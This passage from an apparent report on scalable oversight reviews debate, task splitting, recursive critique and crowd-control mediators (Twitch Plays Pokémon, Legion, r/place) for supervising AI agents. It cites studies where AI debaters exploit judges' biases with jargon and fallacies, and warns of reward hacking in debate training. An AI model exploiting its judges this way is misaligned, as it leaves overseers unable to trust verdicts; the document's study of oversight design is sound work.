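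The researchers also used the labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though they scored candidates both with and without the correction above and reported whichever worked better.

Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys, not from actual specialists, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula magnifies them. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly rejected 10% of the correct answers in their own fields, the estimate would drop from 70% to about 64%. In practice, fields also overlap, and many questions don't come with a list of options. The method looks most useful for auditing a system's overall accuracy. It reveals little about whether any particular answer is right, unless the system chose the option that a specialist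 ruled out.

### Letting two AI systems find the piece to check

In all of these methods, people have to divide the judgement. Debate gives much of that work to AI, because each of the two opposing systems has a reason to direct the judge to the weakest point in the other's case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge might need to read in an ideal case. One debater writes out the result of every step in a long computation. The other either accepts the computation or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 locate the disputed step and three are used to check it.

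The result assumes that the judge can check one step perfectly and that an honest debater can always find the error. A person reading persuasive prose is in a much worse position. Two recent experiments measured how well lay judges do in practice.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

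| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The 16-point rise in the larger study probably overstates the benefit of debate. Its debate group started below 50%, so even people who guessed again at random would have improved. The final scores are a fairer comparison. By that measure, debate beat the single adviser by about nine points, close to the ten in the COVID-19 study. Debate seems to help people judge better, but judging is still slow, as tasks in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each.

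Carro and colleagues also tried pooling judges. A simple vote within small groups was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individual judges in the same data averaged 61.3%, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This is convenient for an operator, because collecting separate votes is much easier than organising a discussion.

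When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

How much debate helps also depends on the type of task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who could not see a source text, because the debaters revealed the relevant passages. Debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding.

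A debater can also win by exploiting the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, and only 30% of participants correctly identified that side. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

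Judges in that study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap may come from differences between the stories. The gap is still large enough that an operator should show each debate in both orders, to different raters.

Training could make exploitation more common. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied debate with an AI judge, warns that debaters trained with current methods will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

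### How errors compound

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and raters judge each step correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that they judge all 20 correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The effect of individual mistakes depends on how the pieces fit together. When each person builds on the last person's work, as in the relay, one mistake can ruin the result. When raters check the steps of a finished argument and the operator requires every step to pass, the main problem is false alarms. About a third of sound arguments would fail, but an argument with one broken step would pass only if raters missed that step. Ought's best setting showed roughly this pattern, accepting one false claim and rejecting more than half of the true ones. An overseer may accept this when a bad approval is much worse than a delay.

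#### Redundancy

Defenders of splitting reply that small pieces are cheap to check more than once. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach with language models. For each step, their system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

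1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 98% and an answer needs a two-vote lead, each step is right 99.96% of the time, and all 20 steps are right about 99% of the time. This takes only slightly more than two votes per step on average, about double the work of using one vote per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used the method to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The solution requires just over a million moves, and the system made them all without an error. It also discarded badly formatted answers, because formatting mistakes tended to accompany bad reasoning.

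The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the designers knew the steps in advance, each step needed very little context, and the right move was more likely than any wrong one. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If raters all make the same mistake on 1% of steps, voting cannot raise the chance of getting 20 steps right above 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains mathematically why splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can stop errors from building up. But its guarantees depend on sound local checks, and it excludes debate in general because debaters' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Most human judgements of AI answers probably fall outside the guarantees for the same reason.

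#### Verification stages

How much a separate checking stage helps depends on how accurate the checkers are. In Soylent's shortening test, voters in the Verify stage caught about half of the bad suggestions. A stage that did equally well on the 20-step argument would cut the error rate per step from 2% to 1%, which again gives an 82% chance that every step is correct. Soylent's voters also rejected about one in six good suggestions, so several such stages in a row would discard a lot of good work.

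#### Checking the checkers

If judging an answer is too hard, judging a critique of it might be easier, and judging a critique of that critique easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates. On high-school mathematics questions, people answering alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% when people read two answers and wrote a critique, to 91% when they read two critiques, and to 94% at the next level.

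Some of that gain comes from using more people. For a fair comparison, the researchers calculated how well a majority vote would do with the same total effort. On the mathematics questions, a majority vote over five separate answers scored 82%, compared with 91% for critiques of critiques. On civil-service exam questions the gap was much smaller, with 84% for the majority vote and 86% for critiques of critiques.

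The results were less encouraging when people checked an AI system's answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% with a larger Qwen model's answers, 70% with its critiques, and 66% with its critiques of critiques. The model's own accuracy at that last level was 64%, so the human check added almost nothing. The drop from 70% to 66% may amount to only about three questions, but there is no sign that further levels would help.

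These checks also took 14 to 25 minutes per question, because each person received the original question and all the earlier work. Recursive checking may improve a judgement, but it does not make the task quick for a newcomer.

### Flaws that no single piece contains

Redundancy and verification can catch mistakes within a piece, but they are much less effective when every piece looks fine and the problem is how the pieces fit together. This happened on a small scale in Soylent, when two workers shortened different parts of one sentence. One cut the phrase in brackets and the other cut the main phrase it belonged with, though either cut might have been acceptable alone.

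Ought had the same difficulty when meaning was spread over a whole text. In one review, the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. Remarks scattered through the review, such as a mention that one character had finished college, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quote could correct the impression. Ought hoped that larger trees would solve this, but did not test them.

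An operator can add a separate task that asks a rater only whether the parts are consistent and together support the conclusion. The film claim about China shows that this can be the hardest step, so it should go to the strongest raters, with more time and access to the full text. Spending money on this step is more worthwhile if the verdicts are used to train a model, because raters who see only individual pieces can't penalise the model for flaws in how those pieces fit together.

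Before splitting a task, the operator can plant flaws that are visible only when the pieces are seen together, and test whether raters find them. For example, two functions in a program might each work correctly alone, but one returns a distance in metres and the other expects feet. One group of raters gets the functions separately and another gets the whole program, with the same total time for each group. If the first group misses most of the planted flaws and the second finds them, the task needs raters who see the whole program, even if that means fewer raters.

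## Merging live commands into one action

Splitting a judgement into pieces takes time, which some kinds of supervision don't allow. Someone steering a robot, or watching an AI agent type commands on a live computer, may have only a second or two before the next step. If several people steer together, they need an *input mediator*, a rule that merges their live commands into one stream of control. The rule can be to carry out everyone's commands in turn, take a vote every few seconds, or put one person in charge for a while. Voting has done badly in some experiments, though it sounds like the safest of these.

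### Twitch Plays Pokémon

At first, Twitch Plays Pokémon had no vote or leader, and a program passed every command typed in the chat to the game in order of arrival. The game, Pokémon Red, needs only seven commands: four directions, "a" to accept, "b" to cancel and "start" to open the menu. It carried out one command at a time and ignored any that arrived while the character was still moving. Each move took less than a second. With thousands of people typing, the command that took effect was roughly a random draw from those being typed at that moment. If 70% of people typed "right", the character would go right about 70% of the time.

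Because of the 20-to-30-second lag, the character had usually left the position players were reacting to. The crowd took 17 days to finish the game, which takes one person about 26 hours on average.

#### The ledge

On the third day the character reached a small area that one player can cross in under two minutes, but the crowd needed more than 15 hours. The path runs along the top of several ledges, which the character can jump down but not climb. For part of the way the only useful command is "right", and a single "down" drops the character to the level below, where it has to walk back to the left and start again.

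In *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, Aleta and Moreno saw these failures in the chat log, where stretches of "right" alternated with stretches of "left". The failures don't account for all of the 15 hours, because the first time the crowd got past the hardest part, it lost a battle on the far side and the game sent the character back out of the area.

A simulation showed that the delay could have trapped the crowd even without sabotage. Sabotage was also possible, since anyone could type "down" out of spite. Among the most active players in this area, about 7% typed "down" unusually often, and for 1% it made up more than half of their commands.

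#### Why everyone doing the right thing failed

In the simplest version of the simulation, the crowd always sends the best command for the place where the character was 25 seconds earlier. The character goes round the same loop forever and never reaches the exit.

An easier case shows why. Suppose the character walks along a straight line at one tile a second, and everyone wants it to stop at a gate. The players see it reach the gate 25 seconds late, when it is already 25 tiles past. They all type "left". The character walks back, passes the gate again, and again nobody sees this for 25 seconds. It swings from 25 tiles on one side to 25 tiles on the other, although every player sends a sensible command for what is on the screen. The size of the error is:

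overshoot = speed × delay

Aleta and Moreno then simulated 100 users. Most belonged to a herd that sent the best command for the old position. Some sent random commands, and in some runs saboteurs pressed only "down". With one random user and no saboteurs, the character took almost 3,000 hours on average to get out. Adding more random users cut the time quickly, and the best share was around 40%. Delays of 20 and 30 seconds gave similar results.

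Random commands help because they knock the character out of the loop. Eventually it lands somewhere from which the herd's late commands happen to lead to the exit. This takes a very long time when only 1% of commands are random. Saboteurs slowed the simulated crowd in most cases, but when there was little randomness they could speed it up, because they too knocked the character out of the loop.

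These results come from a simulation, and the 40% figure applies to one map and one way of merging commands. The simulated herd never learns to anticipate the lag, whereas some real players knew about it and tried to allow for it. The timing in the chat log is too coarse to show how many of the odd commands were deliberate. The useful conclusion is that a crowd can agree on a command and still be wrong if everyone is watching the same out-of-date picture, which is another way to lose the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The results don't justify having supervisors press buttons at random.

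A vote at every step would have brought the loop back. With 60 herd members and 40 random users spread over seven commands, each command gets about six random votes, so the herd's choice wins every time. But a five-second vote also slows the character down. During a 25-second delay, it can take only five steps instead of 25 or more, so it overshoots by much less. Voting removes the helpful randomness but also reduces the need for it, and whether it helps overall depends on how long each vote takes.

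### How the majority lost control of the voting system

The developer introduced voting on the sixth day, after the crowd had spent almost 24 hours on another movement puzzle. The program now counted commands for ten seconds at a time, soon shortened to five, and then carried out the most popular one. Many players hated it and protested by typing "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly so that the character couldn't move. Within about three minutes the protest grew from four of these commands a minute to over 300, and it stalled the game for more than eight minutes. The developer removed the voting system, then brought it back a few hours later as an option.

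Players could now type "democracy" to ask for voting or "anarchy" to ask for the old rule. A meter tracked democracy's share of these requests. When it rose above 0.75, the game switched to voting until the meter fell below 0.25. The developer later changed these thresholds to 0.80 and 0.50. Using two thresholds keeps the game from rapidly switching back and forth when opinion is close.

Nearly 400,000 people voted for democracy or anarchy: 54% asked only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy, and 18% for each at least once. Most of the remaining game still ran under anarchy.

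Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If everyone who backed only one side had voted equally often, democracy's share would have been 54 / (54 + 28), or about 66%, which is short of 75%.

The other part is turnout. Voting for a mode and making a move in the game took separate messages, so people had to choose between them. Aleta and Moreno found that votes surged before each switch to democracy and dropped quickly afterwards, because the democrats had got what they wanted and went back to playing. The anarchists then pulled the meter down, although there were fewer of them. If all 28 anarchists in a typical hundred voters keep voting, the meter falls below 0.25 once fewer than ten of the 54 democrats are still voting. Under the later threshold of 0.50, the democrats lose once about half of them stop.

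The players did learn. On day eight the crowd reached the safari zone, where the game limits the number of steps and random wandering would have used them up. After the usual drop in votes, democrats kept voting instead of playing and held on to democracy mode for longer. Later the votes fell again but the meter hardly moved, probably because the anarchists had accepted that this area needed democracy. Very few of them changed their votes, though, and switches from anarchy to democracy always made up less than 5% of votes.

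Whenever the game entered democracy mode, anarchists protested again by typing "start9", and they were still doing so ten days after the first protest. By then, fewer than 10% of the protesters had taken part in the first one.

An operator can fix the turnout problem fairly easily by letting each vote stand until the voter changes it or leaves. *CrowdChess* (Lessel, Vielhauer and Krüger, 2017) used standing votes to let an online audience choose how to combine its chess moves. Standing votes wouldn't have got the democrats over the 75% threshold, but would have made them much harder to remove once they had passed it.

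### Five mediators compared

The Pokémon crowd never faced the same obstacle under both rules in comparable conditions, so its history can't settle which rule is better. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, ran a proper comparison. Their system, Legion, sent live video of part of a computer screen to several Mechanical Turk workers and merged the workers' key presses and mouse clicks. It divided time into short periods called epochs, one second long in the voting experiments, and offered five mediators:

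- *Solo* gives one randomly chosen worker sole control.
- *Mob* passes every command straight through, like Pokémon's anarchy.
- *Vote* adds up the weights of the workers behind each command and carries out the heaviest one at the end of each epoch.
- *Active* gives a random worker control until that worker has sent nothing for five epochs, then picks another at random.
- *Leader* gives control at the start of each epoch to the worker with the highest weight, whose commands then go through immediately.

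The vote and leader mediators both give more weight to workers who agree with the crowd, but they measure agreement differently. For a vote, the weight w_i of worker i changes after each epoch t as follows:

w_i(t + 1) = α w_i(t) + (1 − α) × W_i(t) / N

Here W_i is the total weight of everyone who chose the same command as worker i, N is the number of workers voting, and α is a number below 1 that sets how much the past counts. Suppose three workers start with a weight of 1 and α is 0.8. The two who press "up" end the epoch with weights of 0.93, and the one who presses "left" ends with 0.87.

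For a leader, Legion lists the share of each command in the worker's input, a_i, and in the whole crowd's input, c. It then takes the cosine of the angle between these two lists, a standard measure of similarity, and updates the weight with that:

similarity = (a_i · c) / (‖a_i‖ × ‖c‖)

w_i(t + 1) = α w_i(t) + (1 − α) × similarity

The similarity is 1 if the worker's mix of commands matches the crowd's and 0 if the two share no commands. If the crowd's input is 80% "up" and 20% "left", a worker who pressed only "up" scores 0.97 and one who pressed only "left" scores 0.24.

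Neither formula contains any information about the correct command. Both use agreement as a proxy for skill, which is reasonable only if most of the crowd knows what it is doing.

#### A robot and a spreadsheet

In the first test, workers drove a small wheeled webcam around obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted badly to the left when told to go straight. About three workers voted in an average epoch, a tiny crowd compared with the Pokémon ones. In the second test, workers copied a handwritten table from a photograph into a spreadsheet. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials of each mediator they tested and stopped any trial that reached ten minutes.

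| Mediator | Robot: successes | Robot: average time | Spreadsheet: successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | Not tested |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | Not tested |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

The robot test doesn't show that a leader succeeds more often than a vote. Each method had only ten trials, and with 18 successes out of 20, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 10 to 8 nearly half the time. But chance would produce the spreadsheet test's split of 9 to 0 only about once in 8,000 tries.

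Solo was quick when it worked, but workers who didn't finish soon tended to disconnect, and nobody took over. The active mediator solves this by replacing drivers who disconnect. It chose drivers at random and still matched the leader mediator's success rate on both tasks, so most of the improvement in reliability seems to come from having one driver at a time and a replacement ready.

Choosing the driver by agreement mainly saved time. In one active run, the worker in control got close to the kettle and then drove back and forth without hitting it. Under the leader rule, someone who does this while the others press "forward" loses weight, and another worker takes over. On the robot, leader runs were significantly faster than active runs. On the spreadsheet, the averages of 78 and 100 seconds did not differ significantly.

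### Why votes break up plans

Suppose a robot can go around a box on either side, and half the workers want to go left while half want to go right. Either plan would work. But a few workers miss each vote, so "left" wins one second and "right" the next, and the robot drives into the box, which nobody wanted. The mob has the same problem. A leader can avoid it by making several moves in a row toward the same goal.

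Merging commands is harder in a spreadsheet because workers have many reasonable next steps. One worker starts with the column headings, another starts with the first number, and a third clicks on a different cell. Suppose a worker needs 12 key presses to enter a label, and each vote goes that worker's way 80% of the time. The chance of winning all 12 votes is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Other workers would try to fix the mistakes, but their corrections would go through the same voting.

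CrowdChess is a counterexample in which twelve players, none of them strong, had 60 seconds to suggest each move against a computer. Lessel and colleagues worked out which move each of six rules would have picked in all 31 positions and scored the moves with a chess program. A plain vote picked the best available suggestion in 20 positions. Weighting the votes by past performance did so in 22, as did following the player with the best record. Picking a player at random did so in 16.

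On average, 14% of the suggestions were better than the plain vote's choice, and 18% were better than the choice of a leader picked by agreement. The difference is too small to rank the rules with any confidence, but voting clearly didn't collapse as it had on the spreadsheet.

This is probably because a chess move is a complete decision, while a single key press means little without the ones that follow. In chess, the opponent also waits, everyone sees the same board, and players can discuss a plan, as they did in 15 of the 31 turns. An operator who wants to use votes should therefore ask people to vote on larger steps, such as "go round the left side" or "finish the headings first", and then let one person or program carry them out.

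*Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems* (Lasecki, 2013) describes Chorus, a later system in which workers jointly held a conversation with a user by proposing whole replies and voting on them. An assistant built this way answered more than 84% of users' requests correctly.

### The risk in a single leader

A leader chosen by agreement can do a lot of harm before their agreement score falls far enough for someone else to replace them. With an α of 0.9, if a leader with a weight of 0.95 suddenly starts sending commands that nobody else would send, their weight falls to about 0.86 after one epoch and 0.77 after two. A rival who stays at 0.80 would then take over after two seconds if epochs last one second. That delay is fine for a robot near a kettle, but it is long enough to delete a folder or send an email.

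Lasecki and colleagues acknowledge that putting one worker in control trades some trust for speed, and that operators may have to accept more delay to get reliability where errors have consequences.

The agreement score can also fail when no worker is malicious. In an early version of Legion, workers could see which command the crowd had chosen, and they learned to copy it because agreement raised their bonus. When workers all copy the crowd, their agreement doesn't show who is competent. Legion's designers therefore hid the chosen command and told workers only whether the system had last followed them or the crowd. With the command hidden, several workers wrote to complain that the interface wasn't obeying them, and the designers suspect that workers who felt ignored left earlier.

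Confidence is another way to choose who decides. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 80 people who drove two simulated robots for six seconds each and said which one responded faster. The researchers then paired these answers on a computer. When the two people in a pair disagreed, following the more confident one gave better results than always following the more accurate one.

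The benefit shrank when one person was much better than the other. It could become a loss when both were poor judges of their own accuracy. The pairs never worked together, and their task was to choose a robot rather than steer one. Confidence is probably a worse guide in AI oversight, given how persuasive AI systems can be.

### Slowing the system down

The aggregation method may matter less than how fast the system moves. In *Speed Over Strategy* (2026), Song ran 8,010 simulations of crowds steering an agent along a path. The agent's speed explained between 46% and 97% of the variation in how far it strayed, and the aggregation method explained between 2% and 29%. These percentages depend on the range of speeds and methods simulated, so they could differ in other setups. The direction of the result makes sense, though, because overshoot grows with speed under any of these methods.

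The best speed also depended on the path. It was about 2 metres per second on a circle and 1 metre per second or less on a square, where delayed commands make sharp corners difficult. Adding people helped little with sudden turns. In runs where the agent moved at 5 metres per second and 30% of participants were saboteurs, going from 5 to 200 participants reduced the error by 28.5% on the circle but by only 2.6% on a zigzag. Delay was the limiting factor on the zigzag, and adding people does not shorten it.

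People who respond late also leave old commands in the queue. In *Real-time Internet Control of Situated Human Agents*, Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan studied a 2018 event in which thousands of people online steered two performers around the MIT campus to solve a mystery. For each performer, a human operator read the crowd's chat and passed on commands through an earpiece. Roughly the first 40% of the messages between one action and the next often referred to the action that had just happened, so a program that simply counted those messages would tend to repeat that action.

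Both crowds completed all 11 missions in about an hour, so a human mediator can work. But the operators often relayed commands that had appeared only once in the preceding chat, or not at all. Judging by the published match rates, this was true of more than half of one operator's commands. The operators may have missed messages, screened out dangerous requests or wanted to keep the story moving. Some users noticed the mismatch and complained that the event was scripted. A human mediator in an oversight channel should therefore log which requests led to each command, so someone can check whether the crowd was in control.

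### Choosing a rule for supervising an AI agent

An AI agent that works on a computer can usually wait, which is a big advantage over a robot or a live game. If it pauses before a step, the supervisors have time to vote on that step separately. The operator should therefore decide which steps are worth a pause before deciding how to merge commands for the rest.

If an agent takes one step every two seconds, and supervisors need 20 seconds to notice a problem and respond, the agent will take about ten more steps before a correction arrives. This is acceptable if someone can undo those steps. If not, the agent has to go more slowly or stop at checkpoints, regardless of which mediator the operator picks.

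| Situation | Rule that fits best | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Quick steps, few options, mistakes easy to undo | Leader, with a replacement ready | A leader who stops paying attention |
| Long plans with many possible next steps | Vote on the plan, then let a leader carry it out | Votes on single steps that mix two plans |
| Separate decisions with a minute or more for each | Vote | Mistakes that most voters share |
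| Corrections arrive several steps late | Slow the agent or add checkpoints before choosing a rule | Commands meant for an earlier step |
| Mistakes that are costly or impossible to undo | The agent waits for several people to approve | Pressure to approve quickly |

Pokémon players ran into the problem in the last row on the tenth day. While trying to add a powerful new creature to their team, they permanently released 12 others, including some of their strongest.

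For example, suppose five people supervise an agent that maintains a company's software. They vote on what it should do this afternoon. One of them then directs the work, and another takes over if that person stops responding or the others keep objecting. Before the agent deletes data or publishes anything, it waits until three of the five approve that particular action. Every command includes the number of the step it refers to, so the program can discard it if the agent has already moved past that step.

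The program that merges these commands should be separate from the agent. If all five people type instructions into the same conversation, the agent has to decide whom to obey, which gives it too much say in its own supervision. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that models trained to serve one user have no explicit rule for such conflicts, and may favour whoever writes most assertively or whichever role appears most often.

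Stopping an agent needs a different rule from steering it. Suppose each of the five supervisors has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous step in time, and they notice independently. They will catch the step 99% of the time if any one of them can pause the agent, but only 68% of the time if a pause needs three votes. The one-person rule also causes more false alarms. If each person wrongly objects to 2% of harmless steps, the agent will be paused on nearly 10% of them under the one-person rule and almost never under the three-vote rule.

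For an agent whose mistakes are serious, that is usually an acceptable tradeoff. But the "start9" protest shows the risk of letting anyone block progress as often as they like. A small, known team can probably give every member a pause button and let a majority restart the agent. In a public channel, the operator would need to limit how often each person can use the button.

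## What happens when participants organise themselves

In the systems described so far, an operator decided how to combine people's inputs. On the r/place canvas, Reddit left nearly everything to the participants. It assigned no teams or pictures and held no votes, and anyone could paint over any pixel.

People needed each other because each account had to wait several minutes between pixels. The average picture on the 2017 canvas covered about 630 pixels. One person placing a pixel every five minutes would take more than 52 hours to paint it, even if nobody interfered. A hundred people who agreed on the design could finish it in half an hour.

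### The three editions

Reddit opened the first canvas on April 1, 2017. *Instruction vs. emergence on r/place* (Litherland and Mørch, 2021) notes that it came with a few general rules, such as to be creative and civil, but no stated purpose. Within a day people had formed groups to paint flags, video-game characters and team logos. A copy of the Mona Lisa appeared after about 23 hours, after one user suggested it and supplied a simplified picture for others to copy. Reddit closed the canvas without warning after 72 hours, while 90,000 people were viewing it. Participants later catalogued the result, and *Latent Structure in Collaboration* reduced their list to 830 separate artworks covering 84% of the canvas.

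In 2022 Reddit started with a canvas of the same size and enlarged it twice. During the last few hours people could place only white pixels, so the pictures disappeared. In 2023 Reddit enlarged the canvas six times, and the event also ended in white. Most of the figures below come from Wu and Silva's analysis, which leaves out this last stage.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 72 hours | 83 to 87 hours | About 125 hours |
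| Largest canvas | 1 million pixels | 4 million pixels | 6 million pixels |
| Participants | 1.2 million | 10.4 million | Uncertain |
| Pixels placed | 16.6 million | 150 to 160 million | 123 million |
| Most pixels placed by one account | 545 | 693 | 3,904 |

Published figures for how long these events lasted conflict, though the differences are too small to matter much. Wu and Silva give 72 and 87 hours for the first two editions in their text, but 89 and 81 in a table. For 2022, Mediaweek's *Reddit reveals 2022 highlights in annual Reddit Recap* (2022) gives 87 hours, while a Reddit post quoted in Carrico's *Digitized Love, Pixelated War, and the Joy of Discovery in r/Place* gives about 83.

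The participant counts are a bigger problem. Wu and Silva's total for 2022 is about ten times Reddit's own and much harder to believe. The post Carrico quotes also supports the lower total. It gives a peak of 5.9 million pixels and 1.7 million people in an hour, or about 3.5 pixels each. The higher total would give each person fewer pixels than that for the whole event. Wu and Silva's count of 78.6 million participants for 2023 implies 1.6 pixels per person and probably has the same fault.

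### How the groups formed

Most groups began on subreddits, Reddit's discussion boards, where members agreed on a design and where to put it. Many moved to Discord, a chat service, to direct the work. Some used overlays, which display the intended picture on top of the canvas to show which pixels are wrong. Others shared scripts that placed pixels automatically, which were already in use in 2017.

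By 2023 Reddit was helping groups coordinate. Tech Newsday's *Reddit returns r/Place* (2023) reported that subreddit moderators could pin locations on the canvas for their members. Participants could also right-click the canvas to see which communities were working on a picture, according to Know Your Meme (2023).

Some groups hardly needed to talk. The Blue Corner, one of the first to form, wanted to turn a corner of the canvas blue, and anyone who saw the edge of the blue area could tell where the next pixel should go. Wu and Silva found that subreddits created just for r/place had relatively few people but the highest average activity. Large gaming communities did much less than expected for their size.

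In 2022, popular Twitch streamers told their audiences what to paint. Fidan Baritci and Kahraman (2024), in *Sanal Cemaatlerin Var Olma Mücadelesi*, studied five busy regions of that year's canvas. They found that groups had formed mostly around national and cultural ties, and that streamers took leading roles in starting and settling conflicts.

A streamer can mobilise people much faster than a discussion board can. Félix Lengyel, known as xQc, had 233,000 viewers at one point during the event. If one in ten had placed a pixel when he asked, they could have covered about 60 average-sized artworks within a single five-minute wait between pixels. An oversight channel would count them as 23,300 raters, but the effective number would be close to one because they were all following the same person's request.

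Groups also negotiated. Litherland and Mørch describe groups that couldn't remove a foreign object from their picture and reworked the design to include it. For example, the Mona Lisa ended up with a Swiss flag. People jointly editing a rulebook for an AI system could likewise accept clauses that nobody would have chosen, because removing them would take too much effort.

### Larger groups and wasted work

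Wu and Silva counted a participant as part of a picture's coalition if that person placed at least one pixel matching the final version. They called an action wasted if it repainted a pixel in the colour it already had. For example, if a vandal changes one pixel of a flag and 20 defenders click on it together, the first click repairs it and the other 19 are wasted, but all 20 defenders have to wait before they can place another pixel.

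In all three editions, larger coalitions wasted a larger share of their actions. The median member of a coalition with over 1,000 people also placed fewer pixels than the median member of one with up to 100. This fits what psychologists call social loafing, where people put in less effort in a group than they would alone.

The definition of a coalition may exaggerate this difference. It counts passers-by who happened to place one matching pixel as members, and a huge flag will have many of them. They would lower the median even if the people who cared about the flag worked as hard as anyone.

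Waste rose less steeply with coalition size in 2023 than in 2017. Wu and Silva suggest that overlays, chat services and scripts helped large groups avoid duplicating work, though they acknowledge other possible causes. The 2017 results are more reliable because the later participant counts are doubtful. If the same accounting error inflated the later coalition sizes tenfold, waste would appear to rise less steeply even if coordination had not improved.

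Despite the waste, people moved into larger coalitions as the 2017 event went on. Wu and Silva compared the canvas at 24, 48 and 72 hours and found a larger share of active participants in big groups each time. This is probably because a finished picture needs defenders at all hours. Activity peaked during evenings in the Americas, so a group with members in several time zones could repair damage while its rivals slept.

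Fewer than 7% of all pixel placements survived to the end. Much of this loss was unavoidable, because the 2017 canvas had room for one million pixels and people placed 16.6 million. At most 6% could have survived, even if nobody had tried to destroy anything. Many of the lost placements were also repairs or improvements to a picture that did survive.

### Which groups succeeded

In *Understanding Community-Level Conflicts Through Reddit r/place*, Vachher, Levonian and colleagues (2020) looked for areas where people kept repainting the same pixels during 15 hours of the 2017 event. They analysed 196 conflicts that lasted at least 100 minutes and that they could link to particular communities. The side with more people won 94% of them.

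The median winning side had 423 people and the median losing side had about 200. Winners were also slightly more active, placing a median of 2.08 pixels each compared with 1.72 for losers. When the losing side was outnumbered, its members would typically have had to place 4.6 more pixels each to match the winners, which was more than most people were willing to do.

This result follows partly from the method. Vachher and colleagues counted the colour that had occupied a pixel longest during the conflict as the winner, and a colour tends to last longer when more people keep restoring it. The study is more informative about how the winning side gained supporters. Every conflict involved several communities, and groups asked their members for help. In one fight over the logo of the video game Heroes of the Storm, fans of the publisher's other games joined the winning side.

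Israeli and Tsur (2023), in *With Flying Colors*, found that the size of a community predicted very little of its success on the canvas. They studied 997 communities that took part in 2017, a third of which left no recognisable mark. When the measure of success accounted for how contested a picture's location was, the number of members explained only 6% of the variation. A model that also used each community's discussions and social connections during the event explained 42%.

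Vachher and colleagues counted people who came to a particular fight, while Israeli and Tsur counted registered members, most of whom may never have placed a pixel. The subreddit for the game League of Legends had 1.96 million members and finished with a logo of 7,114 pixels. The subreddit for osu!, a rhythm game, had 75,200 members and finished with a logo of 6,421 pixels. The osu! logo was simpler, but its location was much more contested. A group called the Black Void, which existed to paint other people's work black, repeatedly attacked it, and the game's fans kept rebuilding it.

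Successful communities more often used the words "plan" and "under" (as in "we are under attack") in their discussions. They also had tighter social networks. Fewer different people replied to each post, and more posts were removed by their authors or by moderators. Israeli and Tsur read this as a sign that focused, moderated discussion helps.

In some cases, a community's success may have influenced its discussions, rather than the other way round. A community has to have a picture before anyone can attack it, so early success may lead to talk of being under attack. The model also did better with data from the event itself than with data from the three months before it, which would happen if a community's success partly influenced its discussions. These correlations are therefore weak support for the advice to keep planning discussions small and focused, though the advice is sensible.

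#### Predicting the outcome early

An operator might want to identify the groups that will end up controlling a shared document while there is still time to respond. Wu and Silva tested something similar on 100 snapshots of the 2017 canvas. They recorded when each coalition started, how many people it had, how large its picture was and how varied its colours were, then trained a program to predict whether the picture would keep at least 11% of its largest area until the end.

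The program's F1 score was 0.09 on snapshots from the first 48 hours and 0.67 on later ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the successes and is usually right when it predicts one.

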